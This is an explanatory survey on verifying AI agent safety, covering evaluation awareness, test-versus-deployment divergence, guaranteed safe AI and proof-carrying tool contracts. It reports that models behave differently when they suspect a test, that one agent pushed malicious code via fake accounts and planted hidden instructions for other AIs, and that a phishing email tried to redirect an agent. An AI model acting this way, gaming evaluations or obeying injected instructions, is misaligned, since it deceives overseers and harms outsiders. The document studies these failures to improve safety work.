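A closed test runs on computers that the testers control. The testers can describe what the agent can reach, reset everything after each run and repeat the test under the same conditions. But a closed test leaves out most of what makes an open environment difficult, such as strangers who reply, websites that change and services the testers have never heard of.

An open test includes all of these, but testers can't list everything that may happen, and they can't repeat the test exactly because other people will have changed the websites. Testers may also cause the harm they are trying to measure. To show that an agent harms outsiders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs without an incident. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and they finish all the runs, they will cause about 30 incidents.

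After the incident, AISI began to build finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This is a guarantee about the environment's boundary, which is much easier to describe than the agent's behaviour. However, each blocked website makes the test less like unrestricted use.

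Simulated websites and people are another compromise, but a model may notice that they are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. In 89% of runs in a separate set of simulated tests, its reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated.

Developers can also limit where an agent operates so that its use resembles the test. If the shop allows its refund agent to visit only 50 websites, it can test the agent on copies of those 50 and update the copies as the originals change. Waymo similarly limits its cars by keeping them off certain roads. Such limits suit an agent with a narrow job, but they would remove much of the value of an assistant that people use to search the whole web.

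### Evaluation awareness as a sampling problem

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or suspects, that someone is testing it. Statistical guarantees based on tests assume that each test is a draw from the deployment distribution. A test that the model recognises is not such a draw, even if the testers copied the task word for word from real use, because the model's input also contains signs of the test. If these signs affect the model's behaviour, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves under test, not in deployment.

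The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working very independently, so the tests were least representative in the scenarios where the risk of losing control was greatest.

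Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, p₁ its failure rate in those cases and p₂ its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂

Suppose a model never fails on tasks it classifies as likely tests and fails on 1 in 100 of the rest. If it classifies 90% of test runs as likely tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If it classifies only 5% of real tasks that way, its failure rate in real use is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or about 1 in 105. The tests would understate its real failure rate by a factor of 9.5.

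The testers could count only the runs without any sign of suspicion. That would leave 100 of 1,000 runs, and even if none of them contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3% by the rule of three. The 100 runs would also not be a fair sample, since they might come from the easiest or most harmless tasks.

Testers cannot be sure that they have found every case in which a model suspects it is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated tests, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked the model afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers identified alignment as at least part of the purpose. The model may have suspected this during the task without mentioning it, or the question may have suggested the idea.

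#### Eight models in 100 simulated scenarios

In these tests, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each model tried to send malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
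| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models from after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

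Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes everything around it is simulated may attack because it expects no one to get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming the person was simulated. Some models also suspect they are in a simulation during real use. A failure in a simulated test is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, while a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety if the model suspected an alignment test.

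### Models that look alike under test conditions

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, expresses the problem formally. Let θ and θ′ stand for two complete accounts of how an agent behaves, inside and outside tests, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that a test produces the record D if θ is true. The two are indistinguishable in the test if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D

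If two agents behave alike under test conditions, no analysis of the test records can tell them apart. A test can only show that an agent belongs to a group of agents that behave alike under those conditions, some of which may behave very differently elsewhere.

The proof is short because it assumes that the space of possible agents contains such a pair. Agarwal made a similar assumption about tests with a limited number of inputs, but in that case a well-chosen extra input could reveal the difference between two systems. If an agent recognises tests, every extra input carries the same signs of being a test, so choosing better inputs doesn't help unless the testers also remove those signs.

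#### The lava gridworld

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava in the test layouts, but they are there only half the time in use, although the lava is just as dangerous. One agent avoids lava everywhere. A second prefers short routes but takes the safe path if it measures a guardrail density above 0.9 around the bridge.

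Santos-Grueiro ran each agent for 100,000 episodes in each setting. The careful agent failed 9 times in the tests and 24 times in use. The conditional agent failed 8 times in the tests and 48,381 times in use. From the test results, a statistician could have concluded with 95% confidence that the conditional agent's failure rate was below about 1 in 7,000, but in use it was almost 1 in 2.

The conditional agent doesn't need to understand that it is in a test or intend to deceive anyone. An agent that has only learned to rely on guardrails could pass every test and fail when the guardrails are absent. Testers would see the same record from a deceptive agent, although the causes and remedies differ.

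In this example, the testers would almost certainly have exposed the conditional agent by removing the guardrails from ten layouts. With a language model, however, nobody knows which sign to remove. It might be the formatting of the instructions, the length of the conversation or the absence of irrelevant events.

#### How much a sign can matter

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use:

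V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use. I measures how much the agent's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested or used. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common, and the agent's only clue correctly identifies which one it faces 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and V is at most about 0.1. An action that never occurs in tests could therefore occur in up to about 10% of real tasks.

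This supports efforts to make tests realistic, but the standard is hard to meet. To limit the difference to the shop's 1 in 10,000, the clue could identify the setting correctly no more than 50.005% of the time. Ordinary differences also count as clues. If the test messages come from March and the agent is deployed in June, the dates alone could reveal which setting it is in.

#### A language model with a switch

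To show that language models can behave like the conditional agent, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to answer "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was in real use. About 1,500 training examples were enough for the model to answer every new prompt correctly when the instructions kept their original wording. When the instructions were reworded, it answered correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its answers contained neither "refuse" nor "comply".

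Santos-Grueiro responds to the objection that ordinary training favours simpler behaviour by pointing to how easy this training was. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch from examples, but not that it would acquire one without them. The results with reworded instructions also suggest that this particular switch depended heavily on exact wording.

#### Evidence from inside the model

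Behaviour in more tests of the same kind can't narrow the class of indistinguishable agents, but evidence about the agent's internal workings might. Santos-Grueiro proposes recording the internal activity s along with the inputs and actions. Two agents that act alike in a test can then still be told apart if

P(s | h, z, θ) ≠ P(s | h, z, θ′)

for some history h of the interaction and some sign z of the test. In the gridworld, the conditional agent has to calculate the density of the guardrails and compare it with 0.9, while the careful agent does not.

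An internal difference alone doesn't prove misalignment, because the careful agent might also register the guardrails without using that information. An inspector would have to show that the signal affects the agent's route, for instance by suppressing the signal inside the agent during a test and checking whether the agent then heads for the lava. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods of reading a model's internal activity are reliable enough for a guarantee.

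### Other agents as part of the environment

Other AI systems can also change how an agent acts. In the hacking test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI found that the agent that attacked the software project had also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Agents that work as a team might influence one another without trying to, by copying what they see.

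A test of a single agent would miss this because the agent has no teammates to copy. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on 1 task in 1,000, such as by faking a result. If 100 such agents work together on one task each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one cheats without copying another. If all the others see it and 90% of them copy it, the average rate of cheating is about 9%, nearly 90 times the rate in single-agent tests. If only half copy it, the average is still about 5%.

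Failures in such a team also cluster. Almost all the agents cheat on one day in ten, and none cheat on the other days. A developer who watches the team for a week therefore has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. If each agent performs one task a day, that week would produce 700 successful tasks, but statistically they are closer to seven independent observations.

If the shop owns all the agents, it can test the whole team as one system. The other agents are then no longer part of the environment, but the tests have to use the same team as the live service. With six models to choose from, there are 53,130 ways to make up a team of 20, not counting the choice of which agents can see each other's work. The shop can't test its customers' agents this way, because it doesn't choose them and may not even know they are there.

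### What a failure rate says about other tasks

All the rates in AISI's simulated tests come from the same 100 hacking scenarios, and they range from 0% to 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings apply to other situations.

Differences this large are useful to someone choosing an agent for similar work. But an average of 1% could mean that a model attacks outsiders in 1% of runs in every scenario, or that it does so in 20% of runs in five scenarios and never in the other 95. In the second case, a user whose work resembles those five scenarios would face a rate 20 times the published average.

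More runs would give a more precise rate for the same 100 scenarios, but little information about a new scenario. The researchers used an automated process to write a varied list, rather than drawing scenarios at random from all the hacking tasks that people give to agents. There is therefore no way to calculate from the results how often a model might attack outsiders across those tasks. Even in a random sample of 100, a kind of task that makes up 1% of the total would have a 37% chance of being absent. A model that never attacked outsiders in that sample could still be prone to doing so in up to 3% of real scenarios, at 95% confidence. Expecting the same behaviour elsewhere requires another reason, such as evidence that a model's trained character carries over to new settings.

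Different lists of test scenarios can give very different results for the same model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulations. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the model tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measured different things, but a reader who saw only the first would form a very different view of the model from one who saw only the second.

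GPT-5.5's result of 0% in AISI's scenarios is also hard to apply elsewhere. The model mostly cited practical obstacles for not going through with an attack, so it might have attacked if the same tasks had been easier.

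## Guarantees that rest on a model of the environment

Unlike test results, a proof can cover situations nobody has tried, but only if it starts from a description of what may happen in them. Some researchers therefore try to write better models of the world and design proofs that remain useful when those models are partly wrong. Others limit what a system can interact with until a short description of its environment is enough.

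### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against the other two. For example, a self-driving car might follow another car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with the specification that the two never touch. The world model assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², that the self-driving car starts to brake within half a second, and that its brakes achieve at least 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car ahead stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The self-driving car travels 10 metres before it brakes and another 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 10 + 33.3 − 25 ≈ 18.3 metres. A verifier can approve any plan that keeps a larger gap at this speed.

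Without the world model, developers could prove that the car brakes whenever its distance sensor reads less than 19 metres, but not that it avoids hitting the car ahead.

The program that proposes driving plans can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each plan before the car follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the world may be simpler than the program, so modelling the world may be easier than making the program understandable. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The researchers grant that this may not be true everywhere.

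They also rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The examples in the table apply their scale to the car.

| Level | World model | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Recordings of past drives |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that generates realistic traffic |
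| 2 | A learned system that produces cause-and-effect models, which people test against models they trust | Thousands of possible models of how drivers react, each with a probability |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked | A traffic model that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Stopping distances derived from mechanics |
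| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The car never sends its motor a command above a set limit |

Developers can mix these levels, for instance by modelling a car's sensors rigorously and its passengers loosely. Level 5 provides the most safety and needs no description of the environment, but most outcomes people care about, such as two cars never touching, do not hold in every possible world.

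Dalrymple and colleagues have similar scales for the other two parts. The top level for specifications would encode everything people might want in every context. For verifiers, they consider only the top three of eleven levels strong enough, starting with methods that let testers know how much of the space is still untested.

### How to allow for errors in the model

The braking proof covers every way the driver ahead might brake, up to 8 m/s², without predicting what that driver will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other complex systems. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all of them. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. A set is easier to get right because it only has to include what people actually do.

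The guarantee assumes that the set includes whatever the car ahead actually does. A car that hits a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than it could by braking. To allow for an instant stop, the self-driving car would need a gap of 43.3 metres instead of 18.3. Widening the set makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also restricts how the self-driving car can drive, and allowing for every possibility would prevent it from driving at all.

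Developers can also estimate the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The system then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and an ε of one in a million, this is 99.9% after 17 minutes but only 37% after 11.6 days. The actual risk may be much lower, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. But by the rule of three, justifying that value of ε would take about three million steps without an error in the model, under the same conditions as in later use.

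A learned system at level 2 can assign probabilities to many models instead of trusting one. If a plan is safe under models that hold 99% of the probability, the estimated risk is at most 1%. However, the estimate is only as good as the set of models, and it doesn't account for mechanisms missing from all of them.

#### Watching for signs that the model is wrong

Developers can also monitor the system while it runs and compare what happens with the model's assumptions. The car could measure its grip on the road each time it brakes lightly. If ice reduces the car's braking to 2 m/s², the proof no longer applies, and the monitor can detect this before an emergency.

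A monitor helps only if an error in the environment model affects something the monitor measures, early enough for the system to react. An error about ice meets this condition, but an error about whether a protein is harmful may not, if the harm appears months after an AI system helped to design it. Allowing a wider set of possible behaviours also makes errors in the model harder to detect, because fewer observations can contradict it.

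Switching the system off when the monitor raises an alarm may be dangerous, because a moving car still needs a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. For example, it might drive at 5 metres per second and assume braking of only 2 m/s², which would let it stop within 8.75 metres, including the half-second delay. But slowing from 20 to 5 metres per second on the ice takes about 94 metres. The backup is safe once the car has slowed down, so the developers also have to prove that the car can safely reach the lower speed.

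The backup's assumptions must also hold when the main model fails. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. Fog that blinds both at once removes most of that benefit. Waymo's remote staff were a backup for cars at traffic lights that had lost power, but a power cut in San Francisco caused too many requests at once for them to handle.

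Finally, developers can limit how long a proof has to hold. They can approve a system for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter plans are easier to verify. However, restarting the step count every 17 minutes reduces the risk over 11.6 days only if each renewal includes new evidence that the model is still right.

### The objection that the world has no complete rules

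Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs work on systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules to put into a proof. They also see little precedent in engineering for guarantees about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that the computer's design was free of errors for every legal input, but it did not show that the rover would land safely.

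The examples from Dalrymple and colleagues range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and the objection affects them very differently. For translating code, the world model consists mainly of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model has to relate the structure of molecules to disease. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of cells and a virus may take years to cause harm.

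A proof about a DNA synthesis machine may not need such a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. Engineers can exactly specify that the machine must never make a sequence on a fixed list. Such a proof would not show that the machine never makes anything harmful, because a sequence that nobody has studied may be harmful and missing from the list. The machine could refuse any sequence that biologists have not shown to be harmless, but it would then be of little use for research.

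The critics' other main point is that even with perfect rules, a prediction needs measurements of the initial state, and small errors in them can grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An initial error of 0.1% reaches about 100% after ten days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days. A model that gives a range instead of a single prediction would still be correct after that, but the range would include almost every possible outcome.

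#### The proponents' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that physics can be accurate enough without being finished. Current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, and a specification can require the system to stay within them. The remaining difficulty is the immense amount of computation. This reply addresses the complaint about missing laws of physics better than the complaint about biology or society, where scientists can't in practice derive the behaviour they care about from those laws.

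They also say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model weakens the guarantee rather than making it false. That is true if the stated uncertainty is large enough, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use.

They also reply that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be possible to model accurately. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. An AI system could also have an accurate model in a form that no person can read or check. And an agent can do damage without reliable plans, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it tried to plant malicious code in a public software project.

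Their most general reply is that every method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This is a good answer to anyone who promises an equally strong guarantee from testing, but it doesn't show that the guarantee is achievable.

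The two sides disagree less about logic than about which specifications are achievable. The critics accept that proofs about rough approximations over short periods may be possible. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand, and hope that AI can help. So far, AI has helped more with the verifier than with such models, because a computer can check a proof that an AI system finds but has no comparable way to check whether a model of society is true.

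### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into work on this approach, according to its *Funded projects*. Dalrymple led the programme, Safeguarded AI, at its launch. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical businesses under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

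The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from the specialised AI work to mathematical tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

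The tools are meant to let large groups of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs that people can review. They include runtime monitoring, which would check whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to check the specifications and assumptions.

ARIA's first area of application is cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. The firewall's environment is the messages it could receive. There are about 10³⁶¹² possible messages of 1,500 bytes, but engineers can specify their format exactly, so they could prove that the firewall never lets through a message without a valid key. The proof would still assume that the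 hardware works as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips.

ARIA attributes this choice to urgency and faster feedback, not to the critics' objections. Still, the programme is starting with an environment whose rules people wrote, where both sides expect proofs to work. Ammann also hopes to reach energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design. It is too early to judge how far beyond software the tools will reach, because the programme is due to end in late 2027 and ARIA was still accepting proposals for cybersecurity projects in September 2026.

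### A travel contract that an agent cannot break

The checker in front of the refund agent's payment system was a simple example of limiting what an agent can affect. Ciliberto and colleagues generalize this idea into a method where an agent must prove that each action respects a contract.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

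- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a separate 300-euro payment for the agency. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's five tools, which rate hotels, book rooms, download email, send the passport and collect the agency's payment. It must attach a formal proof to every tool call. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

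Let C(s) mean that a recorded state s satisfies all three clauses. For each tool, a model D(i, s, s′) specifies which states s′ may occur while the tool runs with input i, starting from s. If v is the information the agent can see, it has to prove that

for all s and s′: if C(s), View(s) = v and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

In words, the call must respect the contract in every state that fits what the agent can see, whatever the model allows the hotel or the bank to do. The model must also allow at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, a call the model does not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ that could break a clause.

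In the paper's sample session, the agent wants to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. It asks for a rating and receives a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. The agent then asks for a rating of the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books it for 900 euros. This leaves 1,100 euros, so no valid proof exists for a further booking of 1,200 euros.

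Later the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't on the approved list, without having to recognise the email as a trick. The agent also tries to collect the agency's 300 euros before the consulate has granted the visa, and fails. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the visa has arrived, it can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

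This division of work is efficient because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It also removes the need to list every dangerous action in advance. In driving, for example, it is easier to define a crash than to list all the situations in which accelerating would cause one.

### When obeying the contract makes the world safe

The proofs are about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its money and its passport. To connect the two, Ciliberto and colleagues use a relation ρ(w, s), which means that the record s is a valid description of the world w. They then require that

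if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w)

This is Jackson's distinction between the machine and the world in a new form. The main theorem states that the world stays safe at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries, under seven conditions:

- The proof checker never accepts a false proof.
- The model of each tool covers everything that can happen to the records while the tool runs, including changes from outside.
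- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keeps it in such states between the agent's calls.
- The Airlock runs exactly as specified.
- The records remain valid descriptions of the world (fidelity).
- Any world that a permitted record describes is safe (adequacy).
- The agent can influence the world only through the Airlock (isolation).

None of these conditions requires the agent to be honest or well trained, because the agent is isolated. If it could also send emails directly, the tool models would have to include everything it might do by email, and the Airlock might not be able to approve any call.

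The budget shows how fidelity and adequacy work. For each payment, the Airlock records a limit r before it sends the provider an instruction with a limit u. If a is the amount the provider actually charges, then

a ≤ u ≤ r

Across all payments, the total charge is no more than the total of the recorded limits, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. This bound depends on the Airlock recording each payment before the receipt arrives. If it waited for the receipt, the agent could order several payments in the meantime, and together they might exceed the budget.

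#### What the family still has to assume

The Airlock's developers can prove that it records each payment first, but they can't prove how the payment provider behaves. Several assumptions about tools and outside services remain:

- The provider never charges more than the limit, fees included, and accepts no charge without an instruction.
- The hotel keeps a confirmed room until the confirmation expires. A digital signature can show who sent the confirmation, but not that the room exists.
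- The approved address really belongs to the consulate. The contract also doesn't cover what the consulate does with the passport.
- The language model that rates hotels gives sensible ratings. A hotel could write its description to impress that model.
- The tool models include every relevant outside change, such as a cancellation by the hotel.
- Any outside company that runs the agent's language model can be trusted with what the agent reads. For this reason, the contract hides the contents of the passport from the agent.

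If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 10%, for example, bookings with recorded limits of 1,950 euros could cost up to 2,145 euros. The records would still satisfy the budget clause, but the family would have overspent. Ciliberto and colleagues say the Airlock must then record the limit plus the tolerance.

They suggest that the parties go through all such conditions before signing and, for each one, either prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or knowingly accept that risk. Making the payment provider responsible gives the family someone to claim from, but it isn't evidence that the provider will keep to the limit.

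The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip. If the agent can't find the proofs it needs, nothing happens until the contract expires after 30 days, when the Airlock starts the procedure to return the 300 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They don't determine how often agents would find proofs in time or how much useful work the agents would complete.

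### How the two strategies compare

Ciliberto and colleagues describe their method as a development of guaranteed safe AI for actions taken through tools. The method has a world model, a specification and a checker, but the world model is tiny. In the travel contract, the world model consists of the money committed, the recipients of the passport, the bookings, the hotel ratings, the visa status, the time and the contract status.

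The method is this simple because it gives up most of what a general-purpose agent can do. It suits payments, bookings and access to documents, because records can capture what matters about them. A contract can also limit who receives an email and which documents the agent attaches. But if version C of the refund agent may write anything to a colleague in accounts, the shop needs a model of what that colleague might do after reading the message. The shop can leave free-form email out of the contract, which makes the agent less useful, or include it and face the same problem as Dalrymple and colleagues. Their approach can in principle cover any kind of action, but it can guarantee only what someone has managed to model.

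The strategies also divide the work of describing the world differently. For guaranteed safe AI, experts or AI systems have to model a whole domain, such as traffic or the human body. This is a large task, but many developers could then use the same model. Society should ideally decide collectively which risks are acceptable. With contracts, the family and the agency choose the clauses, and software developers write the tool models. Developers can reuse a proof about payments in a contract that also covers bookings, provided neither tool causes changes that the proof about the other rules out.

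Even a small contract is hard to write correctly. The travel contract allows the agent to book four rooms at 500 euros each for the same night, which would use up the family's entire budget even though every proof would be valid. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest using AI systems to search for such cases before the parties sign.

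A broad specification such as "nobody gets hurt" covers injuries that happen in ways its writers never thought of, as long as the world model includes those ways, whereas a contract prevents only what its clauses forbid. But a broad specification needs an exact definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler substitute may stop matching what people mean once a capable system optimises for it. Neither kind of guarantee covers a harm that nobody has defined.

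Isolation gives some protection against harms that no clause covers. The travel agent could not have attacked a public software project, because none of its five tools would let it submit code. This protection depends on the tools being narrow. It also doesn't help outsiders when the agreed task is harmful. Two companies could use a contract to enforce an agreement to keep prices high, and reliable enforcement would make that agreement more stable. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts may need approval or disclosure, but leave open who should decide.

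### Checking guarantees again when assumptions change

Both strategies produce proofs whose assumptions may later stop being true. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that developers should treat the model, its users, other software and the surroundings as one changing system, and that guarantees about this system last only as long as their assumptions are valid. Each guarantee should therefore have a version number k that ties it to a particular set of assumptions and specifications.

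For each version, Gopinath requires that

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system is the set of courses of events that the system can produce under the current assumptions. L_max contains those it is allowed to produce, and L_min those it must be able to produce. In the travel example, L_max excludes spending more than 2,000 euros, and L_min includes a complete trip with a visa. If the Airlock rejects every call, the system stays within L_max but cannot produce the trip that L_min requires. A similar lower limit would rule out a refund agent that refuses every refund.

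Suppose that halfway through the contract, the payment provider starts letting merchants exceed their limits by 10%, even on existing bookings. Version 1 of the guarantee assumed no such tolerance, so the parties need a version 2 that allows for it. The recorded limits of 1,950 euros now allow charges of up to 2,145 euros. The parties can't switch versions immediately, because Gopinath requires the current state to be compatible with the new version, and pending actions and earlier commitments to keep their meaning. They would first have to cancel a booking or agree on a larger budget. The new version also can't erase a violation under the old one.

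Gopinath proposes spreading this checking across the whole system. Each component would have its own rules, and components could take a shared step only if all those involved agreed and the step satisfied their joint rules. Groups of components could be part of larger groups. Gopinath has proved, with the help of Lean, that under certain conditions the components' guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole system. A network of proof checkers that works this way is still a proposal. Its developers would also have to prove that the software and its effects on the outside world match the model.

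Rechecking a proof does not reveal that an assumption has become false. If the provider is still recorded as allowing no tolerance, the old proof will still pass. Someone has to notice the change, from the provider's announcement or an excessive charge. The parties could give the assumption an end date, so that the Airlock stops making new payments unless the provider confirms its limits every month. A change just after a confirmation could still go unnoticed for weeks, and a late confirmation could interrupt a trip that was going well.

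## Guarantees that do not require a description of the environment

Proofs about world models and contracts on tool calls both stop applying when an assumption about the outside world is false. A guarantee without such assumptions would avoid this weakness. Four approaches seem to offer one: limits on what a system can output, learning methods that work on any data, arguments that a model is too weak to do harm, and trust in a model's character. If any of them guarantees aligned behaviour, a description of the environment is not always necessary.

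The argument that it is a precondition has three premises:

- Whether an action is aligned depends on facts outside the system, not only on the action itself.
- A guarantee has to hold in every situation in a stated set, or in all but a stated share of them.
- Nobody can show that an action is acceptable in a situation without describing the facts that make it acceptable there.

Anyone who guarantees aligned behaviour must therefore describe at least the features of the environment that determine whether the system's actions are acceptable. The description can leave out nearly everything else.

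### Limits on outputs

Suppose the last step of a program rounds its result to a whole number, then replaces anything below 1 with 1 and anything above 10 with 10. However complicated the rest of the program is, a programmer can prove from this step alone that

∀x: f(x) ∈ {1, 2, …, 10}

The proof holds whoever uses the program and whatever anyone invents later. It assumes only that the computer runs the program as written.

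The value of the proof depends on how the number is used. If the number is a film rating, none of the ten outputs can do much harm. If it selects one of ten valves in a chemical plant, printing 7 may prevent an explosion under some conditions and cause one under others.

Some harms depend almost entirely on the AI's output. If the refund agent can order at most 1,000 payments a day of up to 50 euros each, the shop can lose no more than 50,000 euros a day through those payments, whatever customers write. As with the travel contract, this still assumes that the payment provider never pays out more than the agent orders.

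Limiting a system's outputs also limits how much information it can reveal. One number from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a program would need at least 78 such numbers to send a 256-bit secret key. If it may print only ten, it cannot send the key through them, whatever code it uses. It could still reveal more by varying the pauses between the numbers, if somebody measures them. A filter that blocks only the exact text of the key is much weaker, because the program could print the key with every character shifted by one.

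Limiting a system's outputs can't by itself rule out most harms, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on the state of the world. To guarantee acceptable behaviour in every possible world this way, a developer has to restrict the system to outputs that are acceptable in all of them. A chat assistant has no such outputs. "Yes" is harmful if someone has asked whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and "no" is harmful if someone has asked whether to call an ambulance for a heart attack. Silence could also be harmful in the second case. A developer can therefore guarantee a limit on payments or leaked information in almost any environment, but can't guarantee that the assistant gives good advice.

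### Learning from any sequence of data

In online learning, a system makes a decision, receives feedback on it and adjusts before the next one. Some guarantees for such systems hold for every possible sequence of data, even one an opponent chose.

Suppose the shop has ten refund policies and doesn't know which is best. After each message it gives every policy a loss between 0 (handled well) and 1 (handled as badly as possible). A standard method starts by giving all ten policies the same weight and picks one at random for each message, with a probability proportional to its weight. After each message, it reduces the weight of every policy that would have done badly. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of whichever policy turns out to have been best. For N policies and T messages, the method can guarantee that

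regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

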